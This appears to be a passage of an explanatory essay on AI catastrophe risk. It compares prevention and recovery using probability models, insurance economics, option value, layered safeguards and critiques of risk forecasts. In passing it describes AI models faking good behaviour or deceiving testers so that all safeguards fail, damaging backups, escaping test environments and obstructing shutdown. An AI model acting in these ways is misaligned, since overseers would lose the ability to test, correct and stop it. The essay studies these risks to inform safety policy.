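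Those percentages depend on very uncertain inputs. In the preprint, this model's range for how much a full-scale nuclear war could reduce the value of humanity's long-term future was 1 to 90 per cent. The researchers also have ties to resilient-food work, though two of the four had published on AI safety. Their companion study, *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Interventions for Loss of Electricity/Industry*, found 50 to 88 per cent confidence that the first $40 million or so spent on those interventions would do more good than AI safety work, but concluded that AI safety was more important and should get more money in total. Both can be true, because the first dollars spent in a neglected field may do more good than the next dollars spent in a more important one.

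### Why the recovery rate can mislead

Sienicki and Sienicki divide the risk differently. In simpler symbols than theirs,

*R* = *C* × (1 − *Q*) + *N*,

where *C* is the chance that AI causes a civilisation-scale catastrophe, *Q* the chance that humanity then avoids every existential outcome, and *N* the chance of an existential outcome without such a catastrophe. They offer this as a way to keep accounts and give no estimates.

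A sudden takeover that killed billions of people would count towards *d* in the simple model, but here it counts towards *C*, with a *Q* near zero. Gradual disempowerment counts towards *N*, even though people may have had decades to reverse it, so a large *N* doesn't mean that only prevention can help.

*Q* also covers more than survival, since humanity has to avoid all of extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment. Suppose that after a catastrophe the chances of these are 5, 10 and 10 per cent respectively. If they are independent, *Q* is 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 77 per cent. If no catastrophe leads to more than one of them, *Q* is 75 per cent, and if they overlap as much as possible, it is 90 per cent. Estimating *Q* therefore requires knowing how often the three occur together, as well as how likely each one is.

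Sienicki and Sienicki also warn that preventing catastrophes can make the recovery rate look worse. Suppose the 10 per cent in *p* consists of two groups:

| Catastrophes | Chance | Recovery fails in | Contribution to *R* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milder | 8% | 5% | 0.4% |
| Severe | 2% | 80% | 1.6% |
| All | 10% | 20% | 2.0% |

If a government prevents half of the milder catastrophes, their contribution falls to 0.2 per cent and the total to 1.8 per cent. But *p* also falls, to 6 per cent, so recovery fails in 30 per cent of the remaining catastrophes, up from 20 per cent. Society is safer, yet an official who tracked only the recovery rate would report a decline, and could improve the rate by letting more mild catastrophes happen. Fire crews face a similar bias, because putting out mild fires makes severe ones a larger share of those that remain.

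The example also shows why to prevent severe catastrophes first. Preventing half of them lowers *R* by 0.8 points, compared with 0.2 for half of the milder ones, even though it lowers *p* by only one point instead of four.

### Dikes and stockpiles

Economists have studied a similar choice since 1972, when Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker's work on insurance distinguished self-protection, which makes a loss less likely, from self-insurance, which makes it smaller. A good lock is self-protection against burglary, and a safe that limits what the burglar can take is self-insurance. Preventing AI failures is a form of self-protection, and much of recovery is self-insurance.

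Prevention and recovery are substitutes when more of one makes the other less valuable. In the simple model, preventing one percentage point of recoverable catastrophes lowers *R* by 0.2 points if *q* is 20 per cent, but by only 0.1 if *q* is 10 per cent. A society that recovers well therefore has less reason to prevent recoverable catastrophes, though the harm they do is still a reason to prevent them. It has just as much reason as before to reduce *d*.

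Insurance can also encourage prevention. Ehrlich and Becker showed that people who buy insurance have less reason to reduce the size of a potential loss themselves, but may have more reason to make it less likely if careful customers pay lower premiums. An insurer could charge AI companies less if they isolate their test systems. This works only if the insurer can check the precautions and money can compensate for the loss, so it cannot work for extinction.

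*National Adversity* (Ihori and McGuire, 2008) applies the distinction to whole countries. It describes an island that floods every other year without dikes, every sixth year with six-foot dikes, and every eleventh year with fifteen-foot dikes. The island can also store food in dry years for floods. If each flood destroys 66 tonnes of food and the islanders want to eat equally well every year, they have to give up 33 tonnes a year without dikes, 11 with the lower dikes and 6 with the higher ones. Dikes reduce the amount of food they must set aside each dry year, so here prevention and recovery support each other.

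Now suppose that one ministry builds dikes and another runs the stockpile, and they don't coordinate. Since people eat equally well in wet and dry years, the dike ministry sees no harm from floods and builds nothing. The island keeps giving up 33 tonnes a year when it could give up 11 plus the cost of some dikes. Ihori and McGuire call this "self-inflicted moral hazard" and conclude that uncoordinated governments will tend to spend too much on insurance and too little on lowering the odds of disaster.

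This result comes from a model in which the island can store food at a fair price, and it doesn't show that governments make this mistake with AI. Many of them have barely begun to prepare for recovery. But a country with separate agencies for AI regulation and emergencies could gradually make it. If the emergency agency restores services so smoothly that outages seem harmless, the regulator may stop asking why they keep happening.

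### When a safety net weakens care

Moral hazard arises when people take more risks because something shields them from the consequences. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) applies the idea to AI agents whose actions other software can undo. Suppose an AI travel agent asks its user to confirm a booking whenever it is less than 95 per cent sure what the user wants. These questions annoy users, so if wrong bookings are cheap to cancel, the developer may lower the threshold to 80 per cent. The paper still considers recovery mechanisms necessary, but proposes that each use of them lower a lasting reputation score for the agent that caused the problem.

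Moral hazard can cancel the benefit of better recovery. In the case where *d* is 2 per cent, suppose a government halves *q* from 20 to 10 per cent. This alone would lower *R* from 4 to 3 per cent. But if developers then take less care and *p* doubles to 20 per cent, *R* returns to 4 per cent and twice as many catastrophes happen. If carelessness makes irreversible failures more likely, a much smaller increase undoes the gain, because *d* only has to rise from 2 to 3 per cent.

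The strength of this effect is unclear. Denkenberger and colleagues included moral hazard in their comparison. To account for it, one model in the preprint reduced the benefit of resilient foods in a nuclear war by 1 to 10 per cent, and the other by a tenth of that. Both figures were judgements, and they seem reasonable for nuclear war, since being able to feed survivors is unlikely to persuade a president to start one. AI developers, however, make small decisions about safety margins every week, and a slightly wider margin can lose them customers or slow them down.

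AI developers may not pay for recovery from the failures they cause. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm falls on other people, appears late or is hard to trace. If taxpayers fund the emergency services that clean up after AI failures, developers benefit from those services without paying for them. A government can reduce this problem by charging developers for that recovery, at least up to the amount a company can pay.

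### Waiting before an irreversible choice

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) studies decisions such as whether to develop a wilderness. A developed wilderness can't be restored, so if people may learn more about its value later, waiting has an extra benefit that ordinary cost-benefit analysis leaves out.

Economists call this extra benefit quasi-option value. The OECD defines it as the value of the information people gain by delaying an irreversible commitment. It requires uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn.

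Suppose a company is deciding whether to release an open-weight model. The model has an 80 per cent chance of being harmless, with a benefit to society of 10, and a 20 per cent chance of being dangerous, with a harm of 30. Delaying release by a year reduces the benefit from 10 to 8.

| Choice | If harmless | If dangerous | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 10 | −30 | 2.0 |
| Wait a year, learn nothing, release | 8 | −30 | 0.4 |
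| Wait a year, learn which it is, release only if harmless | 8 | 0 | 6.4 |

Releasing now has a positive expected value, but waiting is much better if tests during the year will show whether the model is dangerous. That information is worth 6.4 − 0.4 = 6. If the company would learn nothing by waiting, releasing now is better. Waiting also gains little if a competitor is about to release an equally dangerous model.

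This is a reason for delay that doesn't depend on the most pessimistic estimates of risk, but anyone who asks for a delay should be able to say what they expect to learn from it. Delay does permanent harm too. If a model could speed up the development of a drug, some patients may die during the year who would have lived had the drug come sooner. Anyone weighing a delay has to count these losses on the same terms as the losses from release.

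### Layers that fail together

Developers often plan to stack several safeguards, so that a failure has to get through all of them. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* uses each layer's chance of failing given that the layers before it have failed. Multiplying the layers' separate failure rates instead assumes that they fail independently.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much it matters whether safeguards fail independently. If ten safeguards each fail 10 per cent of the time, and their failures are independent, all ten will fail together only once in 10 billion cases. If they always fail together, the chance remains 10 per cent, and nine of the ten add nothing.

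Even a small shared weakness can account for most of the risk that every safeguard fails. Suppose each of ten safeguards fails 10 per cent of the time, but in one case in a hundred a single cause, such as a model that deceives its testers, defeats all ten. The chance of total failure is then about 1 in 100, roughly a hundred million times higher than if the safeguards failed independently. Adding an eleventh safeguard with the same weakness would hardly change it.

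Dung and Mai examined seven techniques for aligning AI and seven conditions in which a technique may fail. These are six of the techniques:

| Technique | What developers do | Conditions, out of seven, in which it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Reward answers that people rate highly | 5 |
| AI feedback | Let another AI rate the answers, using written principles | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong training | Train a capable model on a weaker supervisor's judgements | 6 |
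| Debate | Have AI systems argue against each other before a human judge | 5, perhaps 6 |
| Representation engineering | Find and change how a model represents ideas such as honesty | 2 |
| Scientist AI | Build a system that explains and predicts but pursues no goals | 1, perhaps 3 |

The first three are the easiest to add to current models, but they share five weaknesses. They may fail if AI abilities jump suddenly, if a model learns early in training to fake good behaviour, or if judging an answer is about as hard as producing it. They may also fail if narrow training in something harmful, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave generally, or if a model behaves well only in situations like those it trained on. Debate and representation engineering share only the last weakness, so Dung and Mai think combining them deserves much more research. Scientist AI seems to avoid most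 of the problems, but it would probably be less capable, so companies have little reason to choose it.

The counts don't measure how likely each condition is. Dung and Mai describe their analysis as highly exploratory, and they left out monitoring and safety tests. But their advice to value safeguards that fail for different reasons is sound. Suppose an existing safeguard fails 10 per cent of the time. If developers add one that fails 5 per cent of the time, always when the first one does, both fail in 5 per cent of cases. If they instead add one that fails 20 per cent of the time, independently of the first, both fail in 2 per cent of cases.

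All seven techniques try to prevent misbehaviour through training or design, while paper records and offline backups don't depend on the AI's training. A fairly weak recovery measure may therefore add more protection than another training method.

Drills may underestimate *q*, the chance that society can't recover from a failure that gets past prevention. Hospitals might fail to recover from only 5 per cent of the outages in their drills, but an AI capable enough to deceive its testers may also be able to damage backups, so *q* could be far higher.

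### Do the probabilities mean anything?

All of these calculations use invented numbers, and some critics doubt that anyone can supply real ones. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, consider three ways to justify an estimate:

- **From past cases.** Insurers can estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, but there are no past AI extinctions, and nothing else is similar enough.
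- **From a theory.** Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they understand the physics and have observed thousands of small impacts. No comparable theory covers technical progress and government.
- **From personal judgement.** Forecasters can give a number without either, but then a government has no way to explain to the public why it should act on that number.

Their main evidence is a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, in which participants spent months trying to persuade one another but few changed their minds. The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the middle half of the experts ranged from 0.25 to 12 per cent. The median among people with a strong forecasting record was 0.38 per cent.

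A good forecasting record can't settle who is right about such rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never reports a probability below 1 per cent. Under one common scoring rule, it would take around 100 million forecasts to show that the other forecaster is better.

This objection is a serious problem for the simple model. If *p* × *q* is 2 per cent and halving either term takes the same effort, someone who sets *d* at 12 per cent should start with prevention, and someone who sets it at 0.25 per cent should start with recovery. Well-informed people can defend either number, so a government can't use the model to decide where to start.

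The objection isn't a reason to favour recovery, though. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should prefer policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible, and should not restrict AI development. A commenter on the essay asked whether policies shouldn't also do some good if the risk is high, which seems a fair demand. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that restrictions would probably increase existential risk is itself a judgement about probabilities. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they accept that the effects of every policy, including inaction, are very uncertain.

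Some of the three numbers are easier to estimate than others. Organisations can partly measure how well they recover from ordinary outages, and incident reports give a rough idea of how often AI systems fail. The irreversible failures in *d* have neither kind of record, so the objection applies most strongly to them.

### Deciding without the odds

Planners can make some choices without estimating probabilities. A measure that lowers one term of *R* without raising another reduces risk whatever the numbers are, so planners only have to argue about its cost. For example, isolating a test environment before a dangerous experiment makes an escape less likely and gives people longer to respond if something else goes wrong.

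Planners can also rank failures by how reversible they are, using the five conditions for recovery:

| Could people undo it? | Example | Where to put effort first |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, with what they already have | A day without the hospital's scheduler | Practising recovery |
| Only if they have prepared | A long blackout after a faulty AI update | Preparing and testing the restart |
| Only for a limited time | A rogue agent that has reached a few networks | Prevention, fast detection and a means of stopping it that it can't obstruct |
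| No | Human extinction | Prevention |

The ranking shows what kind of effort suits each failure, but not how much to spend. It would also put any imaginable extinction scenario at the top, however far-fetched. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, in which even a tiny chance of an infinite reward outweighs everything else.

A planner can avoid that trap by asking how a failure would happen. Sienicki and Sienicki want separate evidence for each step from the first failure to the permanent outcome. Some steps toward a takeover now have such evidence, because AI agents have escaped test environments and broken into outside systems. No agent has yet kept control of those systems against people determined to remove it. Deciding how many steps need evidence before a government acts still takes judgement, but people who disagree about AI can at least examine a particular step together,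 which is hard to do with only a percentage.
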